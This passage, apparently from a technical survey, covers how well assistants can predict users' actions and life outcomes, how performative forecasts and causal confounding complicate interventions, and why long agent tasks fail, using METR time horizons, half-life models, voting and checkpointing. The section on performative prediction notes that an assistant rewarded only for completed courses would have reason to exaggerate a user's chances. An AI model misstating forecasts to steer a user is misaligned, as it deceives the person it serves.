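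Language models did even worse, although they can read product descriptions. Goel and colleagues had them turn a person's history into search queries for the next product. With the best of three small models, that product appeared in the top ten results 2.06% of the time. A much larger model did about as well as the small ones on a similar measure. When the models had to describe the next ten products, the best model's top ten results contained 1.51% of them.

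### Screen recordings and conversation logs

An assistant that could perfectly predict someone's next action would still have to decide what to do about it. Shaikh and colleagues point out that a person who habitually procrastinates may not want a model to help. In *Deep Personalization*, Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026) predict whether the user would welcome help at this moment, which is closer to what an assistant needs to know.

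The desktop assistant Coco watches a user's screen and maintains a general user model, a description of the user inferred from whatever she does on her computer. Coco writes a note on each stretch of activity and periodically derives broader statements from the notes, such as "she prepares her slides the evening before a meeting". Like the reflections in *Generative Agents*, each statement links to the notes that support it. Coco can revise a statement when new evidence arrives. To decide whether to offer help, it uses its latest notes and the statements most relevant to what the user is doing.

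Coco then learns from her reaction, counting its decision as right if she takes up an offer and wrong if she dismisses it. With this rule alone, Coco would learn to keep quiet, because silence never leads to a dismissal. So it also looks back for times when it stayed silent and she then got stuck, repeated the same operation or asked an AI for help. In a week-long study with ten people, Coco's average F1 rose from 0.199 to 0.515. The study was short, and Coco learned partly from its own guesses about when help would have been welcome.

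Most assistants have no such recordings, only conversation logs, which Shaikh and colleagues compare to seeing people through a keyhole. A log leaves out whatever the user did without mentioning it, such as looking at hotels and rejecting them. Chen and colleagues traced 180 purchases and similar decisions back through Kuaishou users' histories. More than 60% were linked to something from over three days earlier, and 81.8% involved more than one part of the platform. In one case, a search for the electronics brand Xiaomi was linked, through several other activities, to a purchase 12 days later. A model picked out these links and people checked them, so they are plausible influences rather than proven causes. Still, a buyer would be unlikely to describe every step to a chatbot.

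A screen recording also misses things that the user might well tell an assistant. It may show that she opened the hotel's page four times, but not that she is worried her manager will cancel the trip. People in the DRACULA study were hard to predict partly because their purposes changed without their saying so, and people state their purposes in conversation.

More material can also make predictions worse. When Balepur and colleagues added users' chosen research papers to their past choices, GPT-5's F1 score fell from 0.683 to 0.582. The best predictor was past behaviour in the same kind of task. A log of earlier requests may therefore better predict what someone will ask an assistant for, while a recording may better predict what they will do on their phone. None of these studies compared the two for the same people. A recording also captures far more private information, including messages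 from people who never agreed to be recorded.

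## How far ahead can outcomes be predicted?

LongNAP's forecasts of phone use reach about two minutes ahead, but the results of many decisions take months or years to appear. Before paying for a course, for example, a user might want to know whether she will finish it. How far ahead a model can usefully predict depends partly on whether it has to get every step right or only the result.

### Every step, or only the result

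The chain rule of probability gives the chance that a sequence of h events happens exactly as predicted:

P(e₁, …, eₕ) = P(e₁) × P(e₂ | e₁) × … × P(eₕ | e₁, …, eₕ₋₁)

The probability of a sequence of events is the product of the probabilities of each event, given that the earlier ones happened. If a model is right 90% of the time at each step, it has a 43% chance of getting eight steps in a row right, and about a 0.003% chance of getting a hundred right. To have an even chance of getting all hundred right, it would need to be right 99.3% of the time at each step. An early mistake can also make later ones more likely, because the model bases each prediction on the ones before it. For example, if it wrongly predicts that the user will take the train, it may then predict what she will read on board.

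Often only the outcome matters, and many different paths can lead to it. Suppose a user takes a ten-week course, has a 70% chance of studying in any given week, and must study in at least five weeks to get a certificate. If the weeks are independent, even the most likely sequence, in which she studies every week, has only a 2.8% chance of happening, but her chance of getting the certificate is 95%.

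The outcome is predictable because she can miss several weeks and still succeed. If the certificate required seven weeks, her chance would be 65%, and a forecast of success would often be wrong. A mistaken estimate of her habits would hurt the forecast more than random variation from week to week, because it would affect every week in the same direction. If she really studies in half of all weeks, her chance of completing five is 62% rather than 95%.

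Disease prediction illustrates the difference between the two kinds of forecast. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, a model trained on the health records of about 400,000 people in the UK Biobank, a British research project. The model processes a medical history much as a language model processes text, with each first diagnosis as a token attached to an age. It predicts how likely each of more than 1,000 diseases is to come next, and how soon. To forecast decades ahead, the software randomly draws an event from these predictions, adds it to the history and repeats the process.

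The researchers simulated future diagnoses for more than 63,000 people, starting from what was known about each of them at age 60. In the first year, 17% of the predicted diagnoses were correct. Twenty years later the figure was below 14%, compared with 12–13% for predictions from age and sex alone, so a person's medical history by then added little to predictions of their individual diagnoses. Across the whole group, however, the simulated disease rates at ages 70 to 75 closely matched the real ones.

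Predicting one disease at a time worked better for individuals than predicting the whole path. Shmatko and colleagues measured the single-disease predictions with the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a person who gets a disease above one who doesn't. The AUC averaged 0.76, where 0.5 is chance, and fell only to 0.70 for diagnoses ten years away.

### Value functions

A system can also learn to predict outcomes without predicting the path at all. In reinforcement learning, a value function V estimates the total reward that will follow from a situation s:

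V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. E is the average over possible futures, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the only reward is a reward of 1 for finishing the course, and γ is very close to 1, V is roughly the probability that the user finishes.

The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is a common measure of how far ahead a value function effectively reaches. With γ = 0.99 the reach is 100 steps, and with γ = 0.9999 it is 10,000. A reward at that distance counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The reach in time depends on the length of a step. If a step is 15 seconds of phone use, the two reaches are 25 minutes and about 42 hours. If a step is a day, they are 100 days and about 27 years.

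A system that learned only from final outcomes would get one lesson per course. Temporal-difference learning gets more by correcting each estimate towards the next one:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s′ is the next situation and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the estimate is 0.50 at the start of the third week and 0.70 after the user completes that week's work. If α is 0.1 and γ is close to 1, the system raises the earlier estimate to 0.52 before anyone knows whether she will finish.

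The later estimates still have to be based on courses that people finished or abandoned. Raising γ gives distant rewards more weight without making them easier to predict, and it lets errors accumulate over more steps. If the estimates are inconsistent by 0.01 at every step, always in the same direction, the total error can reach 0.01/(1 − γ), which is 1 when γ is 0.99 and 100 when it is 0.9999.

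### How predictable is a routine?

Some behaviour is random as far as any observer can tell, which limits how well even a perfect model can predict it. *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2010) estimated this limit for people's movements, using three months of phone records from 45,000 people. Each time someone used a phone, the phone company recorded the nearest mast, which gave a location to within about three square kilometres.

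The researchers measured uncertainty as entropy, in bits. An entropy of 6 bits is equivalent to choosing among 2⁶, or 64, equally likely places. If a typical person had moved at random among her usual places, her entropy would have been about 6 bits. Accounting for the order of her past movements and the time she spent in each place reduced it to 0.8 bits, equivalent to 1.74 places.

A result called Fano's inequality turns the entropy S into a limit on accuracy. If a person moves among N places, no method can be right more often than Π, where

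S = H(Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1)

H(Π) = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π)

H(Π) is the uncertainty about whether a prediction is right, and the other term is the uncertainty about where the person is when it is wrong. With 64 places and Π = 0.93, the terms are 0.37 and 0.42 bits, which add up to roughly the measured 0.8 bits. The limit on predictability was close to 93% for most people and at least 80% for everyone, whether they travelled a lot or a little.

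This limit applies to a person's location in the next hour, and people often stay where they are. *From A to B* (2016), which used GPS traces from 604 people, notes that earlier studies found limits above 90% for predicting location in the next time interval. Someone asleep at home at 2 a.m. will probably still be there at 3 a.m., but it is harder to predict where she will go when she next leaves the house.

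Simple methods can predict people's movements with close to the maximum possible accuracy. *Approaching the limit of predictability in human mobility*, by Lu, Wetter and colleagues, put that maximum at 88% for 500,000 people in Côte d'Ivoire. Models that used only a person's recent locations were right 87% of the time for stationary trajectories.

Routine also makes some distant predictions possible. Song and colleagues found that people were at their most usual place for that hour of the week about 70% of the time, and about 90% of the time at night. Predicting that a user will be at her usual place doesn't require her latest movements, so it should work as well for a Tuesday two months away as for next Tuesday, provided her routine stays the same. The prediction would fail if she were in Singapore that day. But this limit applies to a model given only past locations, and an assistant that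 had read her flight booking could do better.

### Predicting lives years ahead

Outcomes such as grades, education and lifespan depend on much more than routine. The best-known test of whether researchers can predict such outcomes is the Fragile Families Challenge, which used data from a study of families with children born around 2000 in 20 large American cities. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020) describes how 160 teams built models to predict six outcomes, including grades, eviction and a parent losing a job.

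To predict each child's grade average at 15, the teams had 12,942 pieces of information about the child, collected between birth and age 9. They could train their models on 2,121 children whose grades they knew. The organisers scored the predictions for other children by R², which is 0 for predicting the mean for everyone and 1 for perfect predictions. The best score was 0.19, so the typical error was only 10% smaller than it would be from predicting the mean. Salganik and colleagues found that the best models were only slightly better than a simple benchmark.

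To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They divide the expected squared error of a prediction f(X) into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E(Y | X))²]

The error in predicting a person's outcome from their record has two parts. Irreducible error is the variation in outcomes among people with identical records. Learning error is the difference between the model's prediction and the true average outcome for people with that record.

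Much of the irreducible error came from events after the record ended. One girl, called Bella in the study, had a happy childhood until age 9. Then her father died, her mother became depressed and Bella began to struggle at school. The cause of an error could also be small and temporary. A boy called Charles took his online classes for one term in the basement, where he often played video games. His average that term was 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, against a predicted 3.15, and it recovered when his mother moved him back upstairs.

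Other causes existed early enough to inform a prediction but were missing from the record or poorly described. Lola had an elderly neighbour who got her ready for school each morning, and no survey question covered that. Hennessey had answered that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four possible answers, which couldn't convey that they physically fought or that her mother sometimes threw her out.

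An assistant's record could plausibly include facts like these. The assistant could also learn of Bella's loss soon after it happened and revise the forecast, although it couldn't have foreseen the loss when she was 9.

However, Lundberg and colleagues point out that adding information about each person can reduce irreducible error but increase learning error, because fewer people share any given combination of facts. Even a model limited to 1,000 facts and their pairwise interactions has 500,500 quantities to estimate. The shortage of examples is worse for slow outcomes in a single person's record. A user may open her email 10,000 times in two years but change careers only twice in her life, so the model has to learn about career changes mainly from other people.

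A short piece of personal writing can help predict an outcome many years later. *Large language models predict cognition and education* (Wolfram, 2025) used essays of about 250 words that British children born in 1958 wrote at age 11 on the theme "Imagine you are 25". A language model converted each essay into a list of numbers, and other models used these, along with measures such as spelling errors, to predict the child's education by age 33.

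The results from essays and surveys contrast with an attempt to predict lifespan. Breen and Seltzer (2026), in *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans*, used American census data on 121,000 men born in 1910 to predict how old each was when he died:

| Outcome | Information used | Years ahead | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades at 15 | Survey and test data up to age 9 | 6 | 0.19 |
| Education by 33 | One essay at 11 | 22 | 0.26 |
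| Education by 33 | Essay, teachers' ratings and genes | 22 | 0.38 |
| Age at death | Census answers at about 30 | 34–65 | 0.013 |

Predictive accuracy doesn't simply decline with time. An essay reflects abilities that are already fairly stable at age 11, and it predicted the children's general cognitive ability with an R² of 0.57. Those abilities affect how long people stay in education. Lifespan depends more on later events and chance. College graduates in Breen and Seltzer's data lived nearly three years longer on average than men with only an elementary education, but many graduates died before 70, and the model predicted an age at death between 76 and 82 for most men.

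R² values for different outcomes are only roughly comparable. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* describes this problem in the Fragile Families Challenge, where 21% of the training cases involved a layoff but only 6% an eviction. A model that always predicted "no" for eviction would be right in 94% of those cases.

Richer records over shorter periods give better results. In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) built the life2vec model from Danish government registers. They turned each person's diagnoses, jobs, income and moves from 2008 to 2015 into a dated sequence, then predicted which people aged 30 to 55 would die in the next four years. The predictions scored 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, about 11% better than the rival methods. Breen and Seltzer describe this as a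 modest ability to classify deaths.

Longer sequences didn't make life2vec noticeably more accurate, but sequences with more health events did. What the record contained mattered more than its length.

Models that predict slow outcomes must also learn from old data. A model that predicts education 22 years ahead must train on people who were children at least 22 years ago, and schools and universities may have changed since. The shopping recommender in the previous section lost most of its accuracy when researchers tested it on purchases from 2020 onwards. But Delphi-2M, which was trained on records up to July 2020, gave similar results for the following two years. Patterns of disease probably change more slowly than the products on sale.

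### Forecasting public events

AI systems have become much better at predicting events in the wider world. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares teams of AI forecasting programs, or bots, with a team of ten professional forecasters. A negative score means the professionals did better. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The summer gap is far too small to show that the professionals were more skilled.

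That result is for the ten best bots combined. When Wilson combined all 274 bots, they scored −12.08. Professionals still held the top four places, ahead of every bot, on a leaderboard that ranked each person and bot individually.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI models with people who have an outstanding forecasting record. But some questions on this benchmark come with the current price from a prediction market, which already combines many people's judgements. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested had reliably beaten the price on these questions. A program that copied the price would have done as well on them as the best forecasters.

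These contests show that a model can make good forecasts from public evidence over several months, but not that it can do the same for a user's private life. If a user asks whether her landlord will renew the lease, there is no market price and probably no news coverage, and her own record may contain most of the available evidence. Forecasters in these contests also can't influence the events, whereas an assistant may be able to change the outcome it predicts.

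### From prediction to intervention

Suppose a user starts a statistics course, and her assistant forecasts whether she will finish. About 30% of people who start this course complete it, and she has completed three of the four courses in her record. If the assistant gives the general rate as much weight as ten past courses, its estimate is (3 + 3)/(10 + 4), or 43%. This is closer to the general rate than to her own because four courses are a short record. If she had completed 30 of 40 courses, the estimate would be 66%.

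Early progress also helps predict whether someone will finish. Suppose 80% of eventual finishers complete the first two weeks on time, compared with 40% of everyone else. If she completes them on time, her odds of finishing double from 3:4 to 3:2, which raises the estimate to 60%.

The most useful part of a student's record for predicting her grades is probably how she did in earlier courses. *Task-specific information outperforms surveillance-style big data in predictive analytics* (Bjerre-Nielsen, Kassarnig and colleagues, 2021) predicted whether 521 Danish university students would have low, medium or high grades. Two years of data on attendance, phone use, social contacts and personality gave an accuracy of 43%, where chance is 33%. Older administrative records, which included school grades and family background, gave 58%. Adding the behavioural data to these records did not improve the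 accuracy.

In the fifth week the user travels to Singapore and falls behind, and the assistant considers sending her reminders. It has a log of 1,000 earlier learners, some of whom received reminders:

| | Finished with reminders | Finished without reminders |
|---|---|---|
| On schedule | 80 of 100 (80%) | 300 of 400 (75%) |
| Behind | 120 of 400 (30%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Everyone | 200 of 500 (40%) | 320 of 500 (64%) |

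Overall, people who received reminders finished less often, but most reminders went to people who were already behind. Both among people who were behind and among those who weren't, the ones who received reminders finished more often. A model trained on the overall figures would correctly predict that someone who had received a reminder was less likely to finish. But if the assistant used that model to decide whether to send reminders, it would wrongly avoid sending them.

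The log gives P(finish | reminder), the chance of finishing among people who received reminders. The assistant needs P(finish | do(reminder)), the chance of finishing if it sends them. Grouping learners by progress helps, but they may also differ in ways the log doesn't record. For example, some may have received reminders because they had asked for help, and those learners may have been more motivated.

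Sending reminders at random would remove such differences, but one person provides very little data. Suppose reminders increase the share of weeks in which she studies from 60% to 70%. A standard test would need about 350 weeks with reminders and 350 without, more than 13 years in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting this. Seven hundred users could provide as much data in a week, but the result would be an average across them, and she might respond differently.

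The forecast itself can also change what she does, which researchers call performative prediction. Suppose a low forecast makes her study harder, so that if the assistant tells her a probability p, her true chance becomes

q(p) = 0.8 − 0.4p

If the assistant tells a user that her chance is 40%, hearing the forecast raises her chance to 64%, so the forecast is too low. If the assistant then tells the next similar user 64%, that user's chance is 54%. Repeated corrections settle at 57%, the only forecast that remains correct after the user hears it.

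Another user might find low forecasts discouraging. If the assistant tells her that her chance of finishing a course is p, her true chance might be q(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p. The only accurate forecast is then 50%, but telling her 90% would raise her true chance to 82%. An assistant rewarded only for accuracy would tell her 50%, while one rewarded only for completed courses would have a reason to exaggerate.

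Lundberg and colleagues recommend that people who base decisions on predictions pay less attention to accuracy and more to whether the decisions improve outcomes. For the course, the assistant should therefore compare her chance of finishing with and without its help. A forecast of 20% is a good reason to act if help would raise her chance to 50%, but not if she has decided she no longer needs the course.

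### What a personal record could improve

None of these studies of distant outcomes used an assistant's record of its conversations with a user, so the record's value for such forecasts has to be inferred. It is most likely to help with outcomes that have happened to the same person before and depend on stable habits, such as whether she will file her tax return late next year. It could also help when it contains plans that general statistics can't reveal, such as a booked flight or a decision to leave a job in the spring.

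A record could also help with long projects by letting an assistant make a new forecast every week, based on what has happened so far. Each forecast then needs to reach only as far as the next decision, rather than a whole year ahead. This works for a course or a savings plan, because the user can change direction along the way. It helps much less with a decision that is hard to reverse, such as selling a house, because the user has to rely on the long forecast made at the start.

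A longer record is unlikely to make an accident or a manager's private decision predictable years ahead, and a detailed sequence of predictions can still fail after many steps. The record may also be little help in predicting how a first marriage or a first business will go, because the user hasn't had one before and the assistant must rely on what happened to other people. If nobody has tried an action in similar circumstances, even a perfect log of the past can't establish what the action would do.

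## Why do long tasks fail, and what keeps an agent going?

When an agent can't learn from logs what an untried action would do, it can take the action and wait for the result. It must still be working correctly toward its goal when the result arrives, and it has many chances to go wrong during a long run.

In the simplest model, every step carries the same small probability p of an error that ruins the task. The probability that the agent is still on course after n steps is

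S(n) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If each step has a 0.1% chance of making the run fail, half of all runs have failed by step 693. If the agent makes errors just as often but catches and repairs nine in ten of them, that chance falls to 0.01%, and half of all runs have failed by about step 6,930, which is ten times as many steps.

The chance of failure here depends on the number of steps rather than the elapsed time. An agent that checks a ticket price every morning for six weeks takes 42 steps, so if each step has a 0.1% chance of failing, the agent has a 96% chance of completing them all. A coding agent might take several hundred steps in an afternoon.

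### How METR measures task length

Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps, so METR measures their length by how long they take people. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An agent then attempts every task six times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the agent's success to the logarithm of the human time t:

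S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the curve predicts success on 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is 30 minutes, the task length at which the curve predicts 80% success.

A long task in METR's sense is like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could do them in parallel, so the horizon is not the same as running time.

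### The half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human task time. Success then halves at regular intervals, as in radioactive decay, and the 50% horizon T₅₀ is the agent's half-life:

S(t) = (1/2)^(t/T₅₀)

Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent that succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks should succeed on 64% of two-hour ones. The horizons for any two success rates p and q have a fixed ratio:

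T(p) / T(q) = ln p / ln q

The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.322. An agent with a 50% horizon of five hours would have an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 37 minutes and a 99% horizon of four minutes.

The model also explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's part and the same chance of completing Tuesday's, it has a 25% chance of completing both. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

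METR's published figures allow a test of the predicted ratio. Ord gives those for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, gives those for GPT-5:

| Agent | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted from half-life | 80% horizon reported by METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |

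Ord thought the first gap was small enough to be noise, but the second is larger and in the same direction. Kwa and colleagues also found that 80% horizons were generally 0.17 to 0.25 times as long as 50% horizons, so agents are less reliable on short tasks than their half-lives imply.

Part of the gap could come from how the curve is fitted. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) points out that the fit has only two parameters, so the 80% horizon isn't an independent measurement. If a new model improves only on very long tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and its 80% point can move to a shorter length even though the model has not become worse at any task.

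### Tasks an agent always or never solves

A larger problem is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The idea of a half-life doesn't apply to tasks the agent always solves or can't begin to solve, so the 50% figure mostly describes the mix of tasks.

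Mixing easy and hard tasks lowers the ratio of an agent's 80% horizon to its 50% horizon, even when every task follows the half-life model. Suppose an agent has a half-life of eight hours on half of the tasks and 30 minutes on the other half. Its overall 50% horizon is about 91 minutes and its 80% horizon about 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.22 instead of the 0.32 expected if all tasks had the same half-life. The failure rate per minute also seems to fall as tasks get longer, because nearly all the remaining successes are on easy tasks, which have a lower one.

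That pattern led Ord to abandon the idea of a constant failure rate in 2026, after another researcher, Gus Hamilton, fitted a curve that allowed the rate to vary. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* concludes that an agent's failure rate falls as it gets further into a task.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's curve can't support that conclusion, because the curve compares tasks of different lengths and never follows one task from beginning to end. If the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for GPT-5, a suitable mix of tasks can produce exactly the same curve whether the failure rate within each task falls, stays constant or rises.

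Running an agent on the same tasks repeatedly helps show whether it fails at random or on particular tasks. An agent that solves half of all two-hour tasks might have an even chance on each one, or it might always solve half of them and never solve the others. It would succeed twice in a row on 25% of the tasks in the first case and 50% in the second. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Zhao reports that 83% of the sets of runs were unanimous, meaning all successes or all failures, whereas independent runs would produce about 60%. An agent that fails a task will therefore often fail again when the task is retried.

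Experiments that lengthen one kind of task at a time avoid the problem of mixing different kinds. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports 10,664 runs that varied the length of several kinds of task. A constant failure rate per step fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, a strong model stayed almost perfect up to some length and then failed. Ord's original idea therefore seems to describe many single kinds of task, though it doesn't describe a varied collection of them.

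Even then, a long task may be harder than a short one repeated. Zhao ran four experiments in which two open models carried out a series of checkable steps, then the same steps as the first half of a series twice as long. In all four experiments, the models did worse on average on the shared steps in the longer series. The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists the models had to read in that version. An agent's reliability on ten-minute jobs could therefore overstate its reliability in the first ten minutes of a day-long job.

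### How much weight can the horizon bear?

Any one horizon estimate is very uncertain. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A larger set of tasks, described in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), narrowed the interval to about 3 to 12 hours. But only 31 of the 228 tasks in that set take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those and used estimates for the rest. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set.

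The estimates of how long tasks take humans are also uncertain. METR leaves out failed human attempts, though a professional giving up after six hours is some evidence that the task takes longer. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including failed attempts raises the time horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person's time usually differs from another's, the horizons would rise or fall by a factor of 2.3.

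The estimated rate of improvement is more reliable, because an error that affects all models equally cancels out. It changed by less than 10% in each of ErnestScribbler's variations. The choice of tasks affects it more. When METR added and revised tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

The same proportional increase in time horizon can require different gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI models, but difficulty rises steadily for longer tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

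Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for visual tasks on a computer than for software, partly because the models didn't see the screen well. It estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

The sharpest criticism is that these time horizons overstate what AI can do in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, extrapolated for leading models from general benchmark scores, with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. The extrapolated figure was 133 times OpenAI's own estimate (roughly 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (roughly 9 minutes). METR did not measure the 26.7 hours, so part of the gap may come from the extrapolation. The companies' data may also include tasks that nobody could complete, an objection Naam discusses.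 If more than a fifth of requests were impossible, no task would be short enough to give an 80% success rate. Still, people who delegate work will sometimes make impossible requests too.

### The November 2026 update

METR released a new version of the measure in November, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months and is near a human working week for the leading models. If the horizon is now 40 hours and keeps doubling at that rate, it will reach 167 hours, a working month, in seven or eight months. Under METR's original trend, it would have reached that length in 2030.

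Progress was weaker where success is hard to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, because software can check those answers immediately. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where it may take months to see that a choice was good. Much of what a personal assistant would have to decide is also hard to check quickly, such as whether reminders are helping someone finish a course.

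Much longer time horizons are hard to forecast partly because they are hard to define. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra of METR doubts that a single time horizon still makes sense for tasks of several weeks. People do most projects of that length together, with comments from colleagues along the way. In its January note, METR observes that its tasks involved no collaboration or exchanges with a person, so the data couldn't show whether an agent with a three-year horizon would need a manager. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* shows that four reasonable models of progress fit METR's earlier data equally well but give very different forecasts.

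The time horizon also barely tests long-term memory. METR makes its tasks self-contained, so neither the person nor the agent needs to know anything beforehand. It compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, and says that someone familiar with the project might need less time. The people whose times set the scale lack that familiarity. An agent has to keep track of its own work within the task, but remembering earlier conversations doesn't help it.

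For the same reason, the horizon could understate what an agent with good notes can do. Suppose a job takes a newcomer two hours but takes someone who knows the project 30 minutes, because she can skip learning how everything works. Under the half-life model, an agent with a half-life of two hours would complete the newcomer's version 50% of the time, and 84% of the time if its notes reduced the job to the 30-minute version. No one appears to have tested this with METR's tasks, and notes can be wrong, as earlier sections showed.

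### Checks and repairs

The first way to extend a run is to catch errors before they spread. People may be better at this than agents. Ord noted that people in METR's tests succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. With a constant failure rate, their success rate at 12 hours would have been well under 1%. That could mean that people correct their earlier mistakes, but it could also come from averaging stronger and weaker people together.

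An agent's best checks don't depend on its own opinion. A coding agent can run the program and read the error messages. An assistant that has moved the Singapore trip to September can check the dates on the hotel's confirmation.

*Run long horizon tasks with Codex* (Choi, 2026) describes a run of about 25 hours by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A plan divided the project into milestones, each small enough to finish in one pass and with its own tests. When a test failed, the agent had to fix the problem before starting the next milestone.

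Repairs can also go wrong. In the example at the start of this section, catching nine errors in ten moved the halfway point from step 693 to about step 6,930. If one repair in ten introduces a new fatal error, the halfway point drops to about step 3,650.

A check also catches only the errors it was designed to catch. A program can run and pass its tests without being what the user wanted. Kwa and colleagues found that agents struggled on tasks without clear feedback, and on such tasks the harness has little to check the work against.

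### Voting on small steps

Where no outside check exists, the harness can ask the model the same thing more than once. It splits the work into small steps, has the model do each step three times separately, and keeps the majority answer. If each attempt is wrong 1% of the time, and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

3(0.01)² − 2(0.01)³ ≈ 0.0003

Half of all runs would then fail by about step 2,330 instead of step 69. With five attempts per step, half would fail by about step 70,000. This takes three or five times as much computing, which is worthwhile if a single mistake would waste the whole run.

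Voting assumes that the model's errors are independent. Suppose one step in a thousand contains an ambiguous instruction that leads the model to the same wrong answer every time. Voting can't remove that error, so half of all runs would still fail by step 693, however many votes the harness collected. The unanimous failures in METR's data suggest that shared errors are common, at least for whole tasks. A different model or a person may notice a mistake that five copies of the same model all make.

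Voting also works only when software can compare the answers. It suits extracting a date from an email, but not writing a difficult letter, because five drafts will all differ and none will have a majority.

### Files, compaction and restarts

A long run outgrows the context window, so the agent needs somewhere to keep its place. Choi calls the files in the Codex run "durable project memory" and considers them the most important technique:

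| File | What it held | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt.md | Goals, limits and a definition of "done" | To keep the agent from building something impressive but wrong |
| Plan.md | Milestones, their tests and notes on decisions | To keep it from changing its mind back and forth |
| Implement.md | Working rules, such as testing after every milestone | To keep each change within the plan |
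| Documentation.md | Current status, decisions with reasons, known problems | To let a person, or the agent, see where things stood |

The files work alongside compaction. A summary may lose the exact wording of an instruction, but the agent can open the first file and read it again. Choi, who writes for OpenAI, ran the project once and without a comparison, so we can't tell which files mattered or how the same model would have done without any.

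Saved progress also lets an agent resume after a crash instead of starting over. Suppose a task takes 5,000 steps, with a 0.1% chance of a crash at each step. If every crash sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs about 148,000 steps on average to finish. If the harness saves the work every 100 steps and resumes from the last save, the chance of a crash at each step stays the same, but each crash loses at most 100 steps of work, and the agent needs about 5,260 steps on average.

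This arithmetic holds only for failures that a person or an automated check detects. If the agent books the wrong week and nobody notices, the harness saves that mistake with the rest of the agent's work, and each restart begins from it.

### Errors that feed on earlier errors

In a real run, as in a long forecast, one mistake can cause others because the agent builds on what it has already written. The constant-rate model leaves this out, since it assumes that each step is equally likely to fail whatever happened in earlier steps.

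The simplest way is for later work to depend on an earlier mistake. Suppose an agent building an online shop notes early on that the database stores prices in pounds, when it actually stores them in pence. The agent then writes the code for the basket, discounts and refunds on that assumption. These parts all agree with each other, so a check that compares them finds nothing wrong. By the time a customer sees a £4 sandwich listed at £400, thirty files need correcting.

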